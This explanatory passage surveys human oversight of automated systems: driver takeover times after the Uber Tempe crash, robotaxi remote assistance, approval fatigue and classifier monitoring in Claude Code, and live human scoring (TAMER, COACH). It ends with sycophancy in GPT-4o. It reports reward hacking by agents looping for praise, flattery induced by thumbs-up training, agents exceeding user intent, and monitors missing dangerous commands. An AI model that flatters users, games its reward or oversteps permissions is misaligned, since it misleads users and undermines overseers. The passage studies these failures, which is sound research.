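The crash is evidence about human override rather than reinforcement learning. The NTSB attributed it to fixed design rules, a distracted driver and a company that didn't check on her, none of which depends on how Uber trained its software. But an agent that learned from takeovers would have relied on the same driver and would have received its only signal 0.02 seconds before impact.

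### How far a car travels during a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from an automated car, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time, from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's response, was 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because people take longer to respond when they have more time to do so. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds.

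| Speed | Distance during an average takeover | Distance with a device in hand | Further distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 30 m | 45 m | 7 m |
| 45 mph | 55 m | 81 m | 22 m |
| 70 mph | 85 m | 127 m | 54 m |

The last column assumes that the driver brakes as hard as the Tempe police found the test car could at the crash site.

These figures suggest that an attentive driver would probably have saved the woman, but only narrowly. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit her. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to take over from there, then braked as hard as possible, would still have been going about 15 mph at that point. The average takeover in urgent situations in the studies was 2.25 seconds, and a driver that fast would have stopped about 7 metres short.

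It is hard to say whether real safety drivers respond faster or slower than people in simulators. Uber told its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel, which should make them faster. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But a list of takeovers leaves out drivers who never took over. People in experiments also have reason to expect an emergency, while a safety driver may go through weeks of uneventful loops before the first one. Zhang and colleagues found that people in experiments responded a second faster the second time they had to take over.

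Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues point out that a substantial minority take much longer than the mean, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for them. Warning everyone much earlier isn't a complete solution, because drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer.

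Some cars give far less warning than even a fast driver needs. In the real-car tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found in simulator experiments that even after taking the wheel, drivers needed eight to ten seconds to steady their steering and speed. An agent that copies its supervisor's corrections would therefore learn from this unsteady driving too.

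### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB, citing decades of research, states that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they are worse at detecting failures when a system fails less often. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship.

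A more reliable car can still be safer even if its driver pays less attention. Suppose a car makes 1,000 serious errors in 1,000 hours and its alert driver catches 95% of them, which leaves 50. A later version makes only 10 errors in the same time, but its bored driver catches half, which leaves 5. The car makes a hundredth as many errors, but the number of missed errors falls only tenfold. A company that still assumed a 95% catch rate would expect one missed error every 2,000 hours and get ten. Complacency does the most damage when a company relies on a high catch rate to justify weakening other safeguards, as Uber did with automatic braking.

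### One remote assistant for 43 robotaxis

Companies that run cars without a safety driver still employ people to help remotely when a car is stuck or can't determine how to proceed. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), about 70 of these remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars providing over 400,000 rides a week. With about one assistant for every 43 cars, they can't watch every car continuously. Even if they spent all their time on duty helping cars, they could spend less than two minutes on the average ride.

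Seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often their remote operators help vehicles, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without this number, outsiders can't tell how much of a fleet's safety record depends on those operators.

The companies were more open about delay, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Reported average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US assistants and 250 for the half who work overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in February that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines.

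At 45 mph, a car travels about 10 metres while a signal makes the round trip at 250 milliseconds each way, and 55 metres during an average takeover. Human reaction time would therefore be the larger problem in avoiding a crash remotely. Most companies don't use their assistants this way. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress its staff had never driven its robotaxis remotely on US roads. Some could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

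A remote assistant can also introduce an error. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Yet all seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### Ninety-seven per cent approved

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. If it asks for permission before running a command, the command doesn't run until the user answers, so takeover time no longer matters. The user only has to read the prompt and refuse the command if it is dangerous.

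Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless.

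To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

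This is strong evidence of habitual approval, and the fall over a session looks like the complacency found in other fields. More surprisingly, about five out of six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. They were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful on real projects. Still, by June 2026, 62% of real users had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or had told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

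Anthropic's earlier *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests a more favourable reading of this behaviour. It found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

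That shift is probably real, but it is weak evidence about safety. When Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are paying some attention, but nobody knows how many dangerous commands they would catch. Watching also gets harder as the agent works for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, and watching a screen for that long is much like a safety driver's job.

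The two readings may describe different users, or the same user at different times of day. Approval and interruption rates can't show which reading applies, because neither measures the share of dangers that users catch. Planting known dangers does measure that share, and companies could also use this method to test users who watch and interrupt.

Missed errors can also affect what an agent learns. In this experiment, a system that treated every approval as a sign of good behaviour would have learned from 86% of testers that the dangerous command was fine.

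### Twice as many changes to review

A user who misses a dangerous command may still have colleagues who check the resulting code. In most software companies, another person reviews a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They reached the target ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

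The review process changed greatly over this period:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and each one was larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably rose more than threefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

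Even so, the company did not later revert a larger share of changes. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring, particularly since lax review should have let more bad changes through.

But He and colleagues note that the revert rate leaves out defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. Even if the rate is stable, the number of reverts rises with the number of pull requests. At the usage levels of April 2026, each developer had on average 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have had without AI. People also have to notice a problem before they can revert it, so if they read less of the code, the revert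 rate could stay flat because they find fewer of the faults.

Review has become less careful at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The rate for other pull requests also fell, to 46% of the early 2024 level, so reviewers seem to have less time for everything. Some of those other pull requests may contain AI-written code that the researchers could not detect.

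### Fewer prompts and safer defaults

The experiment with planted commands suggests that asking people less often would help only a little, because testers caught just 17% of the commands even early in a session. Choosing better questions may help more. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concerned taste or technical direction, but they show that people read a question when they have a real decision to make.

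Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default sent risky commands to an automatic classifier instead of the user on most individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught 6 that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

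Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison covered only flagged sessions, so differences in the work or in the flagging could explain part of the gap.

In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic warns against replacing careful human review with the classifier for high-stakes infrastructure. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour,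 but notes that the classifier missed 11% of planted commands. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Designers can also limit the harm from missed errors by making actions easy to undo. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking or calling the classifier, because users can undo these edits with version control. The great majority of agents' actions may also be reversible. In Anthropic's February study, a model judged only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions to be irreversible. Reviewing those roughly 8,000 actions would be a better use of people's attention than reviewing routine edits. No comparable data show how much harm reversibility prevents, and it can't help once an agent has sent confidential data to a public website.

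For a car, the equivalent is a safe response when nobody intervenes. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The NTSB also cites a closed-course test in which a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

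Uber originally withheld the brakes because of false alarms, and it reported no increase in them after the change. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is little evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

Some robotaxis pull over if they lose contact with their remote assistants, and Claude Code ends the task if its classifier keeps blocking actions and there is no user to ask. Both are sensible defaults as long as stopping is safe. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that a car that loses contact has to find somewhere to stop without the help it may have needed.

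## Live scores from a human trainer

Judging whether a robot did well is often easier than controlling it, and pressing a "good" or "bad" button takes less effort than reading a permission prompt. But the trainer presses the button after the robot has acted, so the score can't prevent that action and can only change what the robot does next.

### Predicting the trainer's score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER for learning from such a button. They wanted agents to learn real tasks without a long run of costly mistakes, so that a car, for example, would not have to learn by crashing into barriers. A TAMER agent has no reward function. A trainer watches it and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ learns to predict the score for each action in each state. The agent then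 takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

TAMER uses only the next score, not a sum of future scores, because it assumes that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences. It also ignores silence, since a trainer who presses nothing may have stopped watching, but Proxy Value Propagation treats a driver's silence as approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first methods similar to modern RLHF.

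Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best programs of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 100 games. Another 19 people trained a simulated car that must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top. Their agents did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts, but then the conventional learner caught up. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program.

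Fewer attempts should mean fewer accidents, but a TAMER agent still has to do something bad before the trainer can give it a low score. It normally tries a new action only when disapproval has lowered its rating of its current favourite below that of another. To teach a delivery robot to avoid cyclists this way, the trainer would have to score collisions, or at least near misses. By contrast, the person guarding the Atari agents could reject an action before it took effect.

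### Which action the trainer meant

If a robot takes ten actions a second and the trainer scores an action 0.8 seconds late, the score arrives eight actions after the one it was meant for. A robot that applied the score to its latest action would learn about the wrong one.

TAMER spreads each score over recent actions, using a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. If an action began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

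$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The two most recent actions get no credit, because nobody reacts that fast, and the six before them get a sixth each. The model then compares the score $h$ with its weighted prediction and corrects itself in proportion to

$$h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat{H}(s_i, a_i)$$

One press therefore penalises five harmless actions along with the harmful one. The harmless actions vary over many presses, so the model can usually learn which action was harmful. It can't if the same action always comes first. If a robot always slows down before rolling off the kerb, for example, the model will penalise slowing down too.

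The right delay also depends on what the trainer is waiting to see. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to images and tested it on Atari Bowling. A network trained beforehand compresses two screens, or 51,200 numbers, into 100, so the agent has much less to learn from the trainer's scores. The software also stores every score and reuses it many times. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 scores per session. Six of the nine agents bowled better than their trainers by the end, while the original TAMER and two standard deep learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time.

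Trainers scoring the bowling agent usually waited for the pins to fall, so their scores came two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The delay density suggested for the original TAMER would give actions that old only about 1% of the credit. A flat density reaching back four seconds gives them more than half, and it produced better agents when Warnell and colleagues compared the two. If a designer assumes quick reactions but the trainer waits to see how a crossing turns out, the penalty for a collision may be assigned to the emergency stop that followed it.

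### The same action, praised and then punished

TAMER assumes that each action in a given state deserves a fixed score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. Participants scored each step on a slider from −50, labelled with a mild electric shock, to +50, labelled with praise and treats.

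The researchers had programmed the dog in advance. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same acceptable route, a detour around the green squares. The scores for its first step differed:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked straight through the green | +9.8 |
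| Acceptable: took the detour | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the detour in a dog that had been doing worse and punished it in one that had been doing better. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat a score as an advantage, the quantity that RECAP estimated for its robots:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of the state if the agent keeps following its current policy $\pi$. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for the bad dog, 0 for the acceptable one and −4 for the good one.

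The scores for the bad and good dogs have the signs the formula predicts. But the acceptable dog behaved exactly as it always had, so its score should have been about 0, not −18.3. Perhaps people lost patience with a dog that never improved. The experiment is strong evidence that scores depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, and weaker evidence that they follow this formula.

The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each score to adjust the policy directly. At every step it updates a running record $e$ of recent actions, and then the policy's weights $\theta$:

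$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})}$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_{t+1}\, e$$

The fraction is the change in the weights that would make the action taken $d$ steps ago more likely. A positive score $f$ moves the weights in that direction, a negative score moves them in the opposite direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. If the agent takes ten actions a second and the delay is 0.8 seconds, $d$ is 8. The factor $\lambda$ is below 1, so older actions count for less.

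A score of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, so the trainer can praise a good habit less and less as the agent adopts it, and can stop once the agent behaves well. This saves a lot of human time, but when the trainer leaves, the policy stays as it is, including any faults the trainer never noticed.

### Praise that makes a robot move

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds. The trainer had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. Credit from a +1 or −1 press halved for roughly every half-second back in time, while credit from the +4 button reached back over minutes and could reward a whole sequence of actions.

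The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or shuttling between a ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of them. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how to use the algorithm well, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

One of the TAMER failures matters for safety. The trainer used a rapid burst of praise to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once for staying, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a burst of praise for staying, so a single press lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. A delivery robot with this fault could respond to mild praise for waiting at the kerb by entering the road. COACH avoids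 this fault because any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer's scores express a reward, a preferred policy or an advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges in all three cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) had earlier extended COACH to deep networks.

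### Why adding up praise goes wrong

Letting the agent plan ahead to collect as much praise as possible over time may not work better, because people praise more than they blame. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more praise than blame, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game mostly praised them.

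Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step that looks reasonable, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that walks in circles for ever collects

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$$

while one that walks five steps to the goal, where the task ends, collects only about 4.1. To make the goal worth reaching, the trainer would have to score the last step at more than +10. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would take more than +100, and with a factor of 1 no finite score would be enough. The agent isn't being disobedient. It is reward hacking, and the trainer's kindness created the loophole.

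Knox and Stone tested an agent that planned ahead, using score models that 19 people had produced in the two-hills task. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. These failing agents collected more predicted praise than those that reached the top. The people had trained short-sighted agents, so they might have scored a planning agent differently. In a second experiment, people trained agents live in a small maze at five different discount factors. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting models contained a loop that gave the agent more praise than blame.

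Giving only negative scores does not solve the problem. If every step scores −1, the agent tries to finish as quickly as possible, which is fine when reaching the goal is the only way to finish. But if falling into a pit also ends the task, and the pit is two steps away while the goal is five, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the total penalty is 1.9 points for the pit and 4.1 for the goal, so the agent jumps into the pit. For the same reason, a delivery robot that receives only negative scores might get its highest total score by crashing early.

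Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a better remedy, which is to let the agent experience the task as continuing. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and can earn more praise, so in the example both circling and reaching the goal are worth 10. A little extra praise for progress is then enough to make the agent prefer the goal. In the maze, this made training with a discount factor of 0.99 work for almost all trainers.

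Agents that planned ahead also learned something about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual path after training, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, while no agent with a factor below 0.9 did. A robot that has learned only which steps earn praise may fail to find another route when roadworks close its usual one.

The maze had 30 squares, so the software could recalculate the value of every square many times between moves. When it concentrated its updates on squares near the agent, as it would have to in a complex task, performance dropped sharply. Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted learning for current applications. They also added a pit to the maze, and the continuing version still did best. But they compared how often and how quickly agents reached the goal, not how often agents fell into the pit.

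### Choosing a policy by its scores

A supervisor can also score a whole run instead of single actions, and use the scores to decide which of several finished policies to keep in service. In *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider a company with $N$ policies trained on recorded data. This data doesn't reliably predict how a policy will perform once it chooses its own actions, so the company has to try the policies out.

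Each run gets the score

$$S = \alpha_1 \sum_t r_t - \alpha_2 \times (\text{number of actions the supervisor disagrees with})$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary task reward and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance. After trying each policy once, the software always deploys the one with the highest value of

$$\hat{S}_i + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $\hat{S}_i$ is the policy's average score so far and $n_i$ is the number of times it has run. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, because it judges each policy by how good it might plausibly be. With $\beta$ at 1, a policy that scored 0.5 in its only run gets 1.5, while one that averaged 0.7 over 25 runs gets 0.9. The software tries the less familiar one again.

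Li and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated walking robots and on traffic lights with real traffic data from Hangzhou. Each task had five candidate policies. A common shortcut that needs no trials is to pick the policy with the highest estimate of its own value. The final scores were:

| Task | Upper-confidence-bound rule | Random choice | Highest own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
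| Hopper (one leg) | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Traffic lights | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The rule came close to the best candidate on every task within about 100 runs. The policies' own estimates gave poor results, and the policy with the highest estimate was sometimes among the worst, which is a good argument for outside supervision. But the supervisor in these tests was another trained policy, so its scores were never late, inconsistent or affected by fatigue, as a person's can be.

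### The cost of trying the bad ones

The final scores average only the last ten runs, so they leave out most of the damage done while the software was finding the best policy. The rule has to run every candidate at least once, and some performed very badly. The worst traffic policy led to 1,641 disagreements in a run, compared with 262 for the best. The worst Hopper policy earned a reward of 39, while the others earned more than 3,300.

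If we apply the rule to the average scores of the five Walker candidates and ignore chance variation, each of the two worst policies runs three times in the first 100 runs. That is very few for learning which policy is best, but it may still be too many on a street. If each of those six runs had a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a cyclist, the chance of at least one collision would be 47%.

Li and colleagues point out that average regret, the shortfall compared with always using the best policy, shrinks to zero as the number of runs grows. Later good runs can make up for lost reward, but not for a death. The rule also scores the least-tested candidates optimistically, the opposite of what a cautious supervisor would want. Testing the candidates in simulation first and discarding the bad ones would help.

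The number of disagreements is also an unreliable measure of danger. Choosing the Hopper policy with the fewest disagreements would have meant choosing the disastrous one, which had only 22 per run, compared with 193 for the best policy. It presumably had so few because it fell over almost at once, giving the supervisor little time to disagree.

The second method in the same paper improves a single policy using overrides instead of scores. When the policy's action differs too much from the supervisor's, the supervisor's action takes effect and the software trains on it. Disagreements per run fell from 264 to 81 on Hopper, from 253 to 118 on Walker and from 457 to 147 at the traffic lights, with little change in reward. Li and colleagues say they started from the worst policy in each case, but the Hopper policy they improved already scored 0.70, while the worst candidate scored 0. The experiment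 therefore doesn't show whether overrides can fix a very bad policy.

These studies of TAMER, COACH and policy selection measured game points, learning speed, goals reached and agreement with a supervisor. None counted injuries, breakages or near misses. There is good evidence that a few minutes of scoring can teach a simple skill, but no direct evidence that it makes anyone safer.

### Scores that drift

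A live trainer's standards change during a session. The trainer might give a robot's wobbly first turn 0.8 out of 1 and, ten minutes later, give a much better turn only 0.5. A model trained on the raw scores will learn to rate the wobbly turn higher.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with this drift by comparing scores only within a short time window, when the trainer's standards have had little time to change. If one turn scored 0.5 and another a few seconds later scored 0.6, the software records that the second was better and ignores the exact numbers. Pref-GUIDE builds on an earlier system, GUIDE, which trains a model on live scores so that learning can continue after the trainer leaves. Drift is more serious in this setup because nobody is there to notice when the model is wrong.

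Researchers still disagree about whether live scores can serve as rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of work like COACH as recognizing that live scores are not ordinary rewards. Yet *Pref-GUIDE* cites results in which using them directly as rewards improved performance on difficult visual tasks. Both could be right, since a flawed signal may still work well when it is continuous and the agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop of actions.

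Noisy ratings are easier to handle when the trainer isn't rushed. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded clips of simulated robots. The learning method, R4, seemed to cope with the variation in their ratings, and participants generally did not find the rating difficult. The paper warns that models tested only on simulated feedback may fail when real people give biased or inconsistent feedback. This warning applies to the policy-selection experiments, which used a program as the supervisor.

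## User ratings as reward for chat assistants

A trainer who scores a robot has agreed to teach it and usually watches it throughout, while users of a chat assistant are busy with their own tasks and only occasionally rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With enough users, these ratings still give the company a large, free supply of scores. Like a trainer's score, a rating comes too late to change the reply it judges, and it helps later users only if training on it makes the assistant better for them. The main worry is sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with or flatter users who need a correction or a warning.

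### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

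OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

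A signal can lose its influence without changing at all. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the assistant can reply frankly or flatter the user. With invented scores, the total reward depends on how much weight the thumbs get:

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total, thumbs weighted 10% | Total, thumbs weighted 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
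| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The main reward favours the frank reply throughout, but flattery wins once the thumbs have more than a quarter of the weight.

OpenAI is clear about what it added, how the model behaved and how it decided to launch, but much less certain about the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which the changes together "may have" tipped the balance, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed to the problem. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with the later account but no more specific.

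Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the standard pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results, a decision it now calls wrong.

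The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a version called HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was sycophantic. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

OpenAI says it used users' approval both as a reward in training and as a reason to launch the model. If users like being flattered, an A/B test that measures how much they like the model won't expose the flattery that training on their ratings has introduced.

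### How much do people prefer agreement?

The evidence that people reward flattery is weaker than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies. An automated grader judged how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, they preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gaps in the other two datasets were 10.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

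This corrects the idea that people simply want to hear that they are right. But Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like thumbs ratings, since its voters are the users themselves. Of the kinds of claim that Bhattacharjee and colleagues single out, moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid had the largest gap in Chatbot Arena, at 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, the gap for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points. Whether people reward agreement with invalid claims seems to depend heavily on who is choosing and what the company asks them.

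Even a small preference can matter, because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the direction of the change depends on the covariance, in the original model, between endorsing the user's belief and receiving a high learned reward. If $p$ is the share of replies that endorse the belief, that covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

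where each $\bar r$ is the average reward for that kind of reply. If endorsing replies earn more on average, training at first makes them more common. How far this goes depends on the training pressure. Developers usually balance reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the two kinds of reply are otherwise equally good, the odds of endorsement grow by a factor of $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward and $\beta$ the strength of the optimisation. A model that endorses mistaken beliefs 20% of the time would do so 40% of the time with $\beta\Delta$ at 1, and 83% of the time with $\beta\Delta$ at 3. The users' preference is the same in both cases.

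The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop the increase. To apply it, developers have to recognise unwarranted agreement, which is hard when the user is talking about a partner or boss and only the user's account is available.

Real thumbs ratings show a pattern similar to the votes in Chatbot Arena. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average conversation.

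This finding is a reason for caution about using thumbs ratings as a reward, but it doesn't prove that users preferred the risky replies. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users also choose whether to rate at all. When Sharma and colleagues selected the replies that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the frequency of risky replies did not change much. A broader reward can therefore stop encouraging such replies without discouraging them.

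### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it to please simulated users in four settings:

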